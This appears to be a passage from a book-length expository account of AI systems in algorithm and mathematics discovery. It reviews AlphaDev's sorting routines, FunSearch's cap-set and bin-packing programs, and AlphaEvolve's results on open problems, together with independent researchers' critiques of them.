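The instruction counts for the human fixed-length routines follow from their sorting networks. Sorting four numbers takes five comparators of four instructions each, plus eight instructions for memory, for a total of 28. Sorting five numbers takes nine comparators and ten memory instructions, for a total of 46. For the C++ library, Mankowitz and colleagues used a 43-instruction version of the five-number routine because it translated into more efficient C++. In Justine's translation of that version into C, the fragment with the swap move appears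 three times, which accounts for the three fewer instructions.

The savings on variable routines are larger because AlphaDev organized the work differently. The human routine for up to four numbers checks the length of the list and then calls a separate network for two, three or four numbers. AlphaDev's routine sorts the first three numbers of any list longer than two, and if there is a fourth, a simplified routine inserts it in the right position. Mankowitz and colleagues call this a "completely different approach". It does differ from the benchmark, but insertion sort, which beginners learn, also works by sorting some of the numbers and then inserting the next.

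When AlphaDev optimized the variable routines for running time instead, they ran about 4% to 6% faster than the human ones. A longer program can be faster. AlphaDev's 29-instruction solution to a programming contest problem ran about 12% faster than a 13-instruction human solution because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

### Testing every order

A routine that only compares and copies numbers depends on their order, not their sizes. Three numbers can come in 13 orders if ties count, so 13 tests cover every possible input. Four numbers need 75 tests and five need 541. Passing every test proves that a routine is correct, just as an empty board does for AlphaTensor's schemes.

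The number of tests grows quickly, to 4,683 for six numbers and 545,835 for eight. Sorting networks can be tested with a well-known shortcut, because a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every other list too. Mankowitz and colleagues showed that this is not true in general of programs made of processor instructions. They give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. The shortcut fails because conditional moves can copy values that the preceding comparison did not involve.

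They then proved that the shortcut does work if every conditional move meets an extra condition, and they restricted AlphaDev to such programs. This cut the tests for eight numbers to 256. A modified AlphaDev, guided by correct but longer programs, saved three instructions on the routine for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

AlphaDev also worked on a routine for decoding numbers in a data format used by Google. The format stores seven bits of a number in each byte and uses the remaining bit to show whether another byte follows. To decode 300, a program starts with the byte 10101100, or 172. Programs typically use one instruction to test the top bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev found that adding −128 does both, since it leaves 172 − 128 = 44 and sets a flag in the processor if the bit was on. The routine has 27 instructions instead of 31 and runs about three times as fast.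 However, Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded correct answers on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. This test isn't exhaustive, so the evidence of correctness is weaker than for the sorting routines.

### AlphaDev-S and random edits

To find out how much reinforcement learning contributed, Mankowitz and colleagues built AlphaDev-S, which searches by making random edits. Each edit adds an instruction, swaps two or changes one, and AlphaDev-S usually keeps the edit if it reduces a combination of sorting errors and program length. They gave AlphaDev-S at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev had.

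AlphaDev-S never found a routine that sorts when it started from an empty program. When it started from a human sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's shortest routines for three, four and five numbers in less time. Reinforcement learning was therefore not needed to find the swap move if the search began with the human routine.

AlphaDev's strengths were clearer on variable routines. Its routines ran faster than those of AlphaDev-S, even when AlphaDev-S started from a nearly optimal program. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, while AlphaDev-S examined up to 31 trillion. The speed comparison is slightly uneven because AlphaDev-S could optimize only for length, and the researchers timed its programs afterwards.

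AlphaDev wrote each routine from scratch. Justine describes it as removing instructions at random and checking whether the program still works, which is a fair description of AlphaDev-S when it starts from a human-designed sorting network.

### Shorter and faster routines by hand

Mankowitz and colleagues claimed to have proved that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Their proof was a brute-force search through roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts. Within weeks, Neri (2023), an independent researcher, published two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop, and the other has 15 instructions and no branches.

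The 15-instruction program works on a different principle from a sorting network. It compares all three pairs and packs the three yes-or-no answers into one number. It then looks up that number in a small table to find where each value belongs.

Neri also wrote a plain C version of the three comparators. Two common compilers, which translate C into processor instructions, turn it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine. But in his tests on several machines, AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer than the C version. Neri doesn't claim the C version is original, because it is so straightforward that someone had very likely written it before.

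### Listing every shortest routine

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, searched more systematically, using a program that builds routines one instruction at a time and tracks what each unfinished routine does to every order of the input. The program drops any routine that loses one of the numbers, and when two routines have the same effect, it keeps only one. It also calculates the minimum number of instructions still needed to sort each input order, and drops any routine that cannot finish within the instruction limit.

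The next table compares their search times with those reported for AlphaDev.

| Search | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 1,050 minutes |
| AlphaDev-S, from a human network | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 345 minutes |
| Ullrich and Hack | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

AlphaDev ran on Google's specialized chips, while Ullrich and Hack used an ordinary laptop. Their program had the advantage of rules designed specifically for sorting, though, and its fastest setting discards some of the best routines along with the bad ones. The program also leaves out the instructions that load and store numbers, so AlphaDev's 17 instructions correspond to 11 in their count. Even a general-purpose constraint solver found a shortest routine for three numbers in under a second, but none of the existing methods they tried could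 find one for four.

Researchers found 5,602 shortest routines for sorting three numbers. Most differ only in the order of their instructions or the names of their registers, and together they use only 23 different combinations of commands. AlphaDev's routine is therefore one of many, and a person could pick another that suits a particular processor better.

Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 instructions is the minimum if a program may use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves, a restriction they presume Mankowitz and colleagues intended. It is not the minimum for programs in general, because Neri's shorter programs use a loop or other kinds of instruction.

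AlphaDev failed to improve on the human routine for sorting four numbers because no routine using these instructions is shorter than the ordinary sorting network. Ullrich and Hack established this by enumeration, in a search that took two weeks.

The claim that AlphaDev's routines are faster than human ones is less secure. Ullrich and Hack timed all 5,602 routines alongside AlphaDev's and several written by people. The fastest routine took 5.8 milliseconds to complete the test and the slowest of the 5,602 took 10.9, although all 5,602 had the same number of instructions. AlphaDev's took 6.7 milliseconds and ranked 1,494th, while a simple handwritten version with 18 instructions took 6.6 and ranked 928th. Neri's best routine was slower than AlphaDev's in this test, at 7.1 milliseconds, but faster inside quicksort or merge sort.

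The effect on speed also depends on the surrounding program. Justine found that her own sorting function ran about 7% faster without the small routines. By contrast, *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) reports a 1.5-fold speed-up over classical quicksort from using AlphaDev's routines for sorting three to five numbers. That test used lists of 10,000 numbers that were already sorted.

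### An unexpected saving in a familiar routine

Neither Neri nor Ullrich and Hack point to an earlier sorting routine that uses the swap move, so it may well have been new. People had good reason to miss it, since designers of sorting networks count comparators and the shortened routine still has three. Compilers can remove many unnecessary copies, but Ullrich and Hack explain that standard methods can't remove this one because that requires reasoning about which values can be smaller than others.

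According to Justine, DeepMind's announcement compared the discovery to AlphaGo's move 37. Both look like mistakes at first. For the input 3, 1, 2, the shortened routine leaves the wrong number in P, and a programmer checking it line by line might well put the missing copy back. But while the reason for move 37 became clear only about a hundred moves later, a few sentences can explain why the routine works, using only the fact that B and C are already in order.

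AlphaDev's own 17-instruction program begins with the same two comparators as the human network in the table, although AlphaDev had no example to copy. The program compares the second and third numbers, then compares the larger of them with the first. AlphaDev rediscovered most of a standard sorting network, much as AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences, and then found a way to shorten the end.

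An earlier search through low-level programs produced something closer to an idea, a method that a person can describe without mentioning a processor and apply to a list of any length. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) describes a system called MAKESPEARE, which found a 14-instruction program for sorting longer lists. The program repeatedly passes through the list, swapping numbers a certain distance apart if they are in the wrong order, and multiplies the distance by three quarters after each pass. This turned out to be comb sort, which Donald Knuth had suggested in 1973 and others later rediscovered.

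The swap move removes one copy instruction without changing the method of sorting. Programmers can reuse it wherever the same fragment occurs, and the five-number routine uses it three times. For three numbers, AlphaDev found a surprising sequence of instructions for carrying out an old idea. That result is more modest than the promise in Mankowitz and Michi (2023), *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, that new algorithms would "transform the foundations of computing".

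## FunSearch: short programs that mathematicians could read

FunSearch searches for a short program that builds the desired object, whereas AlphaTensor built its schemes one product at a time and AlphaDev built its routines one instruction at a time. In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that FunSearch had broken records on an old problem in combinatorics, and they argued that people could learn from its programs as well as run them. One program did lead to a new mathematical idea, but when other researchers studied FunSearch's programs for packing items into bins, they could explain one from its code and had to treat another as a black box.

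### Cap sets

The cap set problem concerns a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given number of dimensions.

In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap set has four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The point (2,2) can't be added because it forms a line with (0,1) and (1,0). Their first coordinates are all different, and so are their second coordinates. The line doesn't look straight on paper because it leaves the grid on one side and re-enters on the other.

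The largest cap sets in three to six dimensions have 9, 20, 45 and 112 points. Nobody knows the largest size beyond six dimensions. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, far too many for a computer to check every possible set.

### A greedy builder with one replaceable part

People wrote most of the program that FunSearch uses for this problem. Their part, called the skeleton, sorts all the points by priority and adds them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that gives each point its priority.

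The initial function gives every point a priority of 0, so the skeleton goes through the points in numerical order. In three dimensions this produces the eight points made only of 0s and 1s. Any point with a 2 is excluded because it would form a line with two points already in the set. For instance, (0,2,1) forms a line with (0,0,1) and (0,1,1).

Now suppose the function gives a higher priority to points (x, y, z) where z equals x² + y² modulo 3. Nine points qualify, including (0,0,0), (0,1,1) and (1,1,2), and no three of them form a line. The skeleton therefore builds a cap set of nine points, the maximum. One new line of code has changed almost every choice the skeleton makes. This function is made up, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues print a FunSearch program that also scores points by sums of squares modulo 3 and builds a cap set of 1,082 points in nine dimensions.

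To get a new priority function, FunSearch selects two earlier ones, favoring high scores and short code. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, then adds the heading of an empty version 2. Codey, a language model that Google had trained on a large amount of code, fills in the body. The evaluator runs the new function, measures the cap set it produces, and stores the function if it works. FunSearch repeats this about a million times.

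The functions evolve in ten separate groups, called islands, so that one mediocre idea cannot take over the whole population. Every four hours FunSearch empties the five worst islands and restarts each with a good function from one of the others.

### Reading the 512-point set

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. In three to seven dimensions, FunSearch matched the best known sizes.

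The old record came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch started from the constant function, which gives 2⁸ = 256 points in eight dimensions, and eventually found a set twice that size.

The winning function has many arbitrary-looking constants, but it also raises a point's priority when certain coordinates match, in lines such as `if el[1] == el[-1]: score *= 1.5`. With the coordinates numbered 0 to 7, it compares coordinate 1 with coordinate 7, 2 with 6 and 3 with 5. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call each match a reflection. The point 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 has two reflections, because coordinates 1 and 7 are both 2 and coordinates 2 and 6 are both 1.

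They also noticed that the first 128 points the program added contained no zeros. The grid has 256 such points, and they form a cap set because any three points in a line have a coordinate where their values all differ, and one of those values must be 0. The program kept the half with at least two reflections, which left room for 384 points with zeros, in three more groups of 128.

The 512-point cap set resembles a human design, the 112-point cap set in six dimensions that the mathematician Raymond Hill described in 1973. Both can be built from points without zeros, selected by their reflections, and points with zeros in particular places. But the explicit recipe for the 512 points still needs long lists of allowed positions, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues found by inspecting the points rather than by deriving the lists from a principle.

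### The symmetry in the code

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension than about its size in any single dimension. That size is roughly Cⁿ in n dimensions, where C is unknown. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a larger cap set in more dimensions. For example, two two-dimensional sets of four points make a 16-point set in four dimensions, although the largest there has 20. Repeating this with a 512-point cap set in eight dimensions shows that C is at least the eighth root of 512, about 2.181. A cleverer way of combining cap sets had already given a lower bound of 2.2180, so the 512-point set did not improve it.

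The cleverer way uses an admissible set, a collection of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. Every string has the same number of non-zero digits, but no two strings have them in the same set of positions. Any three strings must also have a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. For example, 002, 020 and 200 form a small admissible set. Larger admissible sets can give better bounds on C.

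FunSearch found a complete admissible set of 12-digit strings, each with seven non-zero digits. The set contains 792 strings, one for each way to place the non-zero digits, and raises the lower bound on C to 2.2184.

The next step was to read the program. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) credits this step to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a co-author of the FunSearch paper, which itself uses only "we". The team first had FunSearch evolve the program further, with a small penalty for every string that received a high priority but could not join the set. As they expected, this made the code easier to interpret, although the new program was longer.

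With shortened names, one of the decisive lines is:

`if x[i] == 2 and x[i-4] != 0: score -= 0.98**(30 - i%4)`

This lowers a string's priority if position i holds a 2 and the position four places earlier isn't 0. The size of the penalty depends only on i%4, the remainder when i is divided by 4. Counting back past the start wraps round to the end, so positions 0, 4 and 8 form a ring. The other conditions each check a single position or positions four or eight places apart, so the 12 positions split into four separate rings of three.

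Suppose positions 0, 4 and 8 hold 2, 0 and 1. The condition is true once, at position 0, because position 8 holds a 1. Rotating the digits to 1, 2, 0 makes it true at position 4 instead, and rotating them to 0, 1, 2 makes it true at position 8. The penalty is the same each time, because 0, 4 and 8 all leave a remainder of 0. Swapping two digits can change the priority, though, because the condition is never true with 2, 1, 0.

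Rotating the digits in any ring therefore leaves a string's priority unchanged. The finished set could still have lacked this symmetry, since the skeleton might have rejected some rotated strings, but the team checked and found that the skeleton had kept them all.

They then guessed that symmetric sets existed for longer strings and rewrote the skeleton to build only those. Each ring could now follow one of seven patterns, and the skeleton added all the rotations to the set at once. For strings of 24 digits, this left about 5.8 million (7⁸) combinations of patterns to consider instead of about 282 billion (3²⁴) strings.

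| Lower bound on C | Digits per string | Non-zero digits | How people found the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2180 | 11 | 7 | Logic solver with handmade restrictions, 2022 |
| 2.2184 | 12 | 7 | FunSearch |
| 2.2194 | 15 | 10 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| 2.2200 | 21 | 15 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| 2.2202 | 24 | 17 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |

About four fifths of the improvement came after the team saw the symmetry. The total improvement was the largest in 20 years, but the best upper bound, which Ellenberg helped prove in 2017, is still much higher, at 2.756.

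Fewer than 1% of complete sets of the 12-digit kind are symmetric, yet all three FunSearch runs that produced such a set produced a symmetric one. AlphaTensor, by contrast, seldom found symmetric schemes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch favors symmetry because a program that treats positions alike can be shorter. They also point to the language model's tendency to write code that resembles human code.

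### What the language model knew

Davis thinks the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. He argues that nobody told the language model which problem it was working on or how its output would be used. It only received two functions and produced a third. A superhuman mathematician given the same input couldn't use its abilities, because it wouldn't know the problem was about cap sets. FunSearch's success therefore can't show how well the model grasps mathematics.

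He overstates this slightly. The prompt follows the layout of the skeleton, whose one-line description of the priority function mentions the cap set, so the model probably saw the name. But FunSearch removes the greedy builder and the evaluator from the prompt, so the model did not see those. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model does not use much context about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

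The model's suggestions were still far better than random edits. Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the model with a program that inserted, deleted and changed operations at random, and had both versions search for a complete set of 3,003 symmetric strings. According to figures that Davis obtained from the team, FunSearch's best run started 1,161 strings short. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model, 75 short after 88,548 calls and complete after about 1.7 million. The random version needed more than a million programs to come within 800 strings, and after 50 million it had never been fewer than 240 short. The model could evidently suggest code changes that were likely to be useful, which doesn't require knowing what a cap set is.

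Davis gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for the symmetry. That seems right for the insight itself, since FunSearch had no way to express the symmetry or predict that it would help with longer strings. But Davis acknowledges that Ellenberg could not have noticed it if the system had stored its method in a neural network. He calls this exchange the most interesting aspect of the project.

This example makes a strong case for readable programs. In DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), Ellenberg said of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something". But the announcement goes too far when it compares the programs to scientists showing their working, because a priority function shows how to build a set, but not why those priorities work or how the search arrived at them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tidied the programs in their supplement by removing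 unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments. They offer no comparable explanation of the program behind the 2.2202 bound.

They also suggest that FunSearch finds objects that a very short program can describe. Davis objects that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. Such a program would take far too long to run to be useful. FunSearch's programs were valuable because they were both short and fast.

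### Packing bins

FunSearch also produced heuristics for online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the packer must put each into a bin before seeing the next. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. The first fit heuristic puts an item into the first bin with enough room. Best fit, which FunSearch started from, puts it into the bin with the least room to spare.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested one heuristic on the OR-Library, a standard benchmark collection. In the sets they used, items are equally likely to be any size from 20 to 100, and each bin holds 150. They evolved another heuristic for item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, where most items are medium-sized and few are very small. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum.

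| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Library, shortest lists | 6.42 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| OR-Library, longest lists | 5.23 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

These are large gains, and the programs are only a few lines long. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) analyzed the heuristics in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* to find out whether experts could explain them. They counted a heuristic as understood only if someone could have predicted from its code that it would beat best fit, so readable code was not enough.

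The OR-Library heuristic passed fairly easily. It is a list of 11 conditions that score a bin by the space left after the item goes in. A gap of 2 or less scores 4, and the score falls to 1 for a gap of 6 or 7. Gaps from 8 to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98, and anything larger scores 0.99. An empty bin is always available and leaves a gap of at least 50, so it scores 0.99. The heuristic therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21, and most of the conditions have no effect.

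For example, suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 60 units free and another has 90. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 10, which no later item can fill because the smallest has size 20. FunSearch's heuristic puts it in the second bin and leaves 40 units, enough for another item. The first bin stays available for an item that nearly fills it.

This strategy works better than best fit only if enough items are still to come. In Herrmann and Pallez's tests with 500 items, the heuristic used about 2% fewer bins than best fit, but with fewer than 90 items it used more on average.

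### The heuristic that experts could not read

The Weibull heuristic is shorter but much harder to explain. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, it calculates a score of (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³, where c is the largest free space in any bin. It then makes the score negative unless the item fills the bin exactly. So far the rule is fairly clear, since it takes a perfect fit if there is one and otherwise nearly always opens a new bin.

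The final line, `score[1:] -= score[:-1]`, subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. A bin's chance of receiving an item therefore depends on its neighbor, even though the neighbor doesn't affect whether the item fits.

Herrmann and Pallez could not tell from the code what the heuristic did, so they compared its decisions with those of worst fit, which puts each item into the emptiest bin already in use. The decisions usually matched, except that FunSearch's heuristic opened a new bin when worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. That threshold appears nowhere in the program. Even after several rounds of experiments, their description only approximates what the heuristic does.

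The researchers conclude that they had studied the heuristic as they would have studied a black box. People could read the program but did not understand it, which weakens the general claim that FunSearch's programs are interpretable. The same system produced both this heuristic and the symmetric priority function, so writing a solution as code helps people understand it only some of the time.

### Two thresholds instead of a formula

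Once they saw that both heuristics avoid awkward gaps, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Each item goes into the tightest bin where it would leave a gap of at most a. If there is no such bin, it goes into one where it would leave a gap of at least b, chosen by first fit, best fit or worst fit. If there is no bin of that kind either, the item goes into a new one.

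This rule used 0.71% fewer bins on average than FunSearch's heuristic on OR-Library-type items, with a = 5, b = 24 and first fit. It used 0.12% fewer on the Weibull items, with a = 1, b = 21 and worst fit. The second margin is tiny, but the rule is much easier to explain, and finding good values for a and b took minutes on a laptop. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that one FunSearch experiment on admissible sets would cost $800 to $1,400 in rented computing.

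The rule also worked on other uniform and Weibull distributions when there were many items and few of them were small. But Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution, while FunSearch's heuristics kept their original constants, so the comparison somewhat favored their rule.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, had already tested how well the original heuristics generalise. They ran five heuristics evolved with language models and five traditional ones on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall, and FunSearch's OR-Library heuristic came second. The Weibull heuristic was the worst of the ten on every dataset, with an average excess almost 20 times that of best fit.

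The OR-Library heuristic probably did well because it reverts to an older rule, first fit, when the bins are large. If a bin holds 10,000 units, nearly every item leaves a gap of more than 21. Those gaps all score 0.99, so the heuristic takes the first bin on the list.

Sim and colleagues also adjusted the numbers inside the evolved heuristics with a standard tuning program, but this made little difference overall. The OR-Library heuristic, which has 20 such numbers, did worse after tuning, even on the kind of problem it had evolved to solve.

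It is also unclear how much human competition FunSearch beat. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on online packing with these distributions, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues call them well studied. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the packer doesn't know the distribution, or had studied sizes drawn uniformly from a range starting at zero. Best fit is a general rule that uses no knowledge of the sizes to come, so a specialised rule had an advantage over it.

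Herrmann and Pallez conclude that FunSearch's bin-packing results do not amount to a mathematical discovery, but they admit that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find their own. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also already described in words the main idea, which was to use the tightest bin only when the fit is very tight and otherwise to leave more space. FunSearch found rules that used this idea, and people turned the idea into a rule they could explain and adjust.

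## AlphaEvolve on open mathematical problems

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves programs as FunSearch does, but it can rewrite much longer ones and gives the language model far more information about the problem. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems and improved on the best known result for about a third of them, mostly by small amounts. Terence Tao of UCLA, a member of the team, developed two of the constructions into papers of his own.

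### From one function to a whole program

The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program can be very crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve draws a program to improve from a database, along with some other successful programs as inspiration.
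2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions, which can include equations or whole research papers.
3. A language model proposes changes, each consisting of a piece of code to find and the code to put in its place.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program, often on easy tests first so that weak programs drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and later rounds build on the better ones.

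One example prompt contains an image-recognition program that is right 86.2% of the time. The model outputs text calling the network too simple and replaces its three blocks of layers with six.

The table compares the system with its predecessor, following Novikov and colleagues.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
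| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions, scores, instructions and background |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Objectives | One | Several at once if needed |

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. Georgiev and colleagues later compared a strong model with one that cost roughly 15 to 30 times less. On a fairly simple problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs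 that included cheaper ones, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

### Search mode and generalizer mode

In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves heuristics that search for one particular object. Each new heuristic starts from the best object found so far and searches for a better one. Early in a run, the heuristics that score well tend to search broadly, while later ones make fine adjustments. The final object may therefore come from a chain of programs, none of which could have found it alone. This is part of why the search is so hard to interpret.

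In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write a single program that builds a good object for every size n. The evaluator tests the program on many sizes and averages the scores. AlphaEvolve produced more general ideas when Georgiev and colleagues showed it only its earlier solutions for small n, where a pattern is easier to spot.

They used both modes on a version of the Kakeya needle problem, which asks how small an area a needle can turn around in. The task is to slide n thin triangles, all pointing in different directions, so that they overlap and cover as little area as possible. Uri Keich's construction calculates each triangle's position from the binary digits of its number, which gives a regular, self-similar pattern when n is a power of two.

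Search mode beat Keich's areas for particular values of n within an hour or two, using visibly irregular arrangements. Generalizer mode first tried simpler rules, such as spacing the triangles evenly and then adjusting them, but these did worse than Keich's rule for large n. After Georgiev and colleagues suggested Keich's construction as a starting point, generalizer mode produced variations that also work when n is not a power of two. How closely the system's results resembled human work therefore depended on what people asked for.

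A program that does well on every test may still not follow the general rule. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an n×n grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. For n = 9, an easy method uses 16 tiles and the best uses 12. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for all n, but tested the programs only when n was a perfect square, such as 9, 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, but when the researchers tried one of them on other sizes, it was unreliable.

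### The results on 67 problems

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. On some of the 36, no improvement was possible because mathematicians had already proved that the known solution was the best.

Here are some of the results. A smaller number is better for the cubes, and a larger one is better in the other rows.

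| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points in a 10×10×10 grid with no five on a sphere or plane | 27 | 28 |
| Points in a 64×64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 cubes of side 1 | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Length of a balanced sequence of pluses and minuses | 1,160 | 380 |

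In the last row, "balanced" means that the numbers of pluses and minuses never differ by more than two, whether you count every position, every second position, every third, and so on.

In the problem of placing points with no five on a sphere or plane, Georgiev and colleagues attribute the gain to AlphaEvolve trying "thousands of different exotic local search methods" until one happened to work. The earlier record came from another AI-assisted search that ran on faster hardware, so trying many methods evidently made up for slower computing.

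A construction doesn't prove that no better one exists. The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that at least 593 can touch the central one, but the best known upper bound is 868, and AlphaEvolve had no way to lower it. Georgiev and colleagues also looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures and found none. This only weakly supports the conjectures, since a counterexample might be hard to find by gradual improvement.

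### A Kakeya set in three dimensions

The finite-field Kakeya problem uses a grid like the one for cap sets, except that each coordinate runs from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p and then starts again at 0. A line repeats the same step until it returns to its starting point, and the step gives its direction. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make the set as small as possible. With p = 5, the three-dimensional grid has 125 points and 31 directions. Each line has five points, so 31 separate lines would need 155 points, but lines can share points.

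In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the set has 53 points.

The main part of the set contains the points (x, y, z) for which y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z are both squares modulo p, where g = (p − 1)/4. When p = 5, g is 1 and the squares are 0, 1 and 4, which are the possible remainders when a square number is divided by 5. The next table follows a line in the direction (1, 1, 1), with all arithmetic modulo 5.

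| Point (x, y, z) | y + x² + 1 + z | y + x² + 1 − z |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 4) | 4 | 1 |
| (2, 4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| (4, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |

Both expressions are always squares, so the whole line is in the set. The set also contains a line in every direction (1, b, c). Along such a line, each expression equals x² plus a multiple of x plus a constant. The starting values of y and z can give the two constants any values, including those that complete the squares. The expressions then become (x + (b + c)/2)² and (x + (b − c)/2)², which are squares at every point on the line.

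About half the numbers modulo p are squares, so requiring two squares leaves about a quarter of the grid, or p³/4 points. The remaining directions, in which x doesn't change, need some extra points in the plane x = 0, but that plane has only p² points.

The improvement on earlier work is small. Mathematicians had already proved that no Kakeya set can have a leading term smaller than p³/4, and Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao published a construction in 2021 with the same p³ and p² terms. AlphaEvolve's formula improves only the part that grows no faster than p.

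### From a construction to a formal proof

Scoring the construction on many primes didn't prove that the formula held for every prime. Georgiev and colleagues asked Deep Think, a reasoning system based on Gemini, to derive the size of the set. The parts of the set overlap, so the derivation required a long but fairly elementary count of the points in more than one part. They compared the resulting formula with the actual sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence in the argument.

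AlphaProof then turned Deep Think's proof into a formal proof in Lean. Three different systems had thus found the construction, explained its size and formalised the proof. People still chose the problem, designed the evaluator and decided which results to pass on. The method also worked only for simple proofs whose ingredients were already in mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics.

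In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of about p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 points, again for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a much-studied family of curves in number theory, to explain why the remaining error grows like p to the power 3/2. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the sizes of actual sets, so Georgiev and colleagues had to check the proof by hand. They did the same for a construction in five dimensions.

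The four-dimensional set is close to human work. After a simple change of variables, it matches Bukh and Chao's construction exactly outside one three-dimensional slice of the grid and resembles it inside that slice. It also combines squares modulo p in much the same way as the earlier human constructions. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve Bukh and Chao's paper, although it may have been in the language model's training data.

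### Nikodym sets and a simpler idea

A set of grid points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Mathematicians expect such a set to contain nearly the whole grid when p is large, so the question is how many points one can remove.

In three dimensions, removing any p² + p points is safe. Each point lies on p² + p + 1 lines, and each removed point can spoil at most one of them, so at least one line survives. To remove more points, one has to choose them so that many of them spoil the same lines.

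AlphaEvolve did this with complicated surfaces described by equations of high degree. The results looked promising, but Deep Think had trouble analysing them. The mathematicians replaced the surfaces with simpler ones and added randomness. For large p, their version removes about 2.44 × p² × ln p points in three dimensions, and a similar formula holds in higher dimensions. This improved on both AlphaEvolve's construction and the best one in the literature. Tao wrote up the proof in a separate paper.

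Here AlphaEvolve's answer was neither the best nor the easiest to explain. Georgiev and colleagues call it "a great jumping-off point for human intuition", and people finished the work themselves. FunSearch's symmetric sets had played a similar role, except that people fed the pattern back into the search.

### A bell curve from an opaque search

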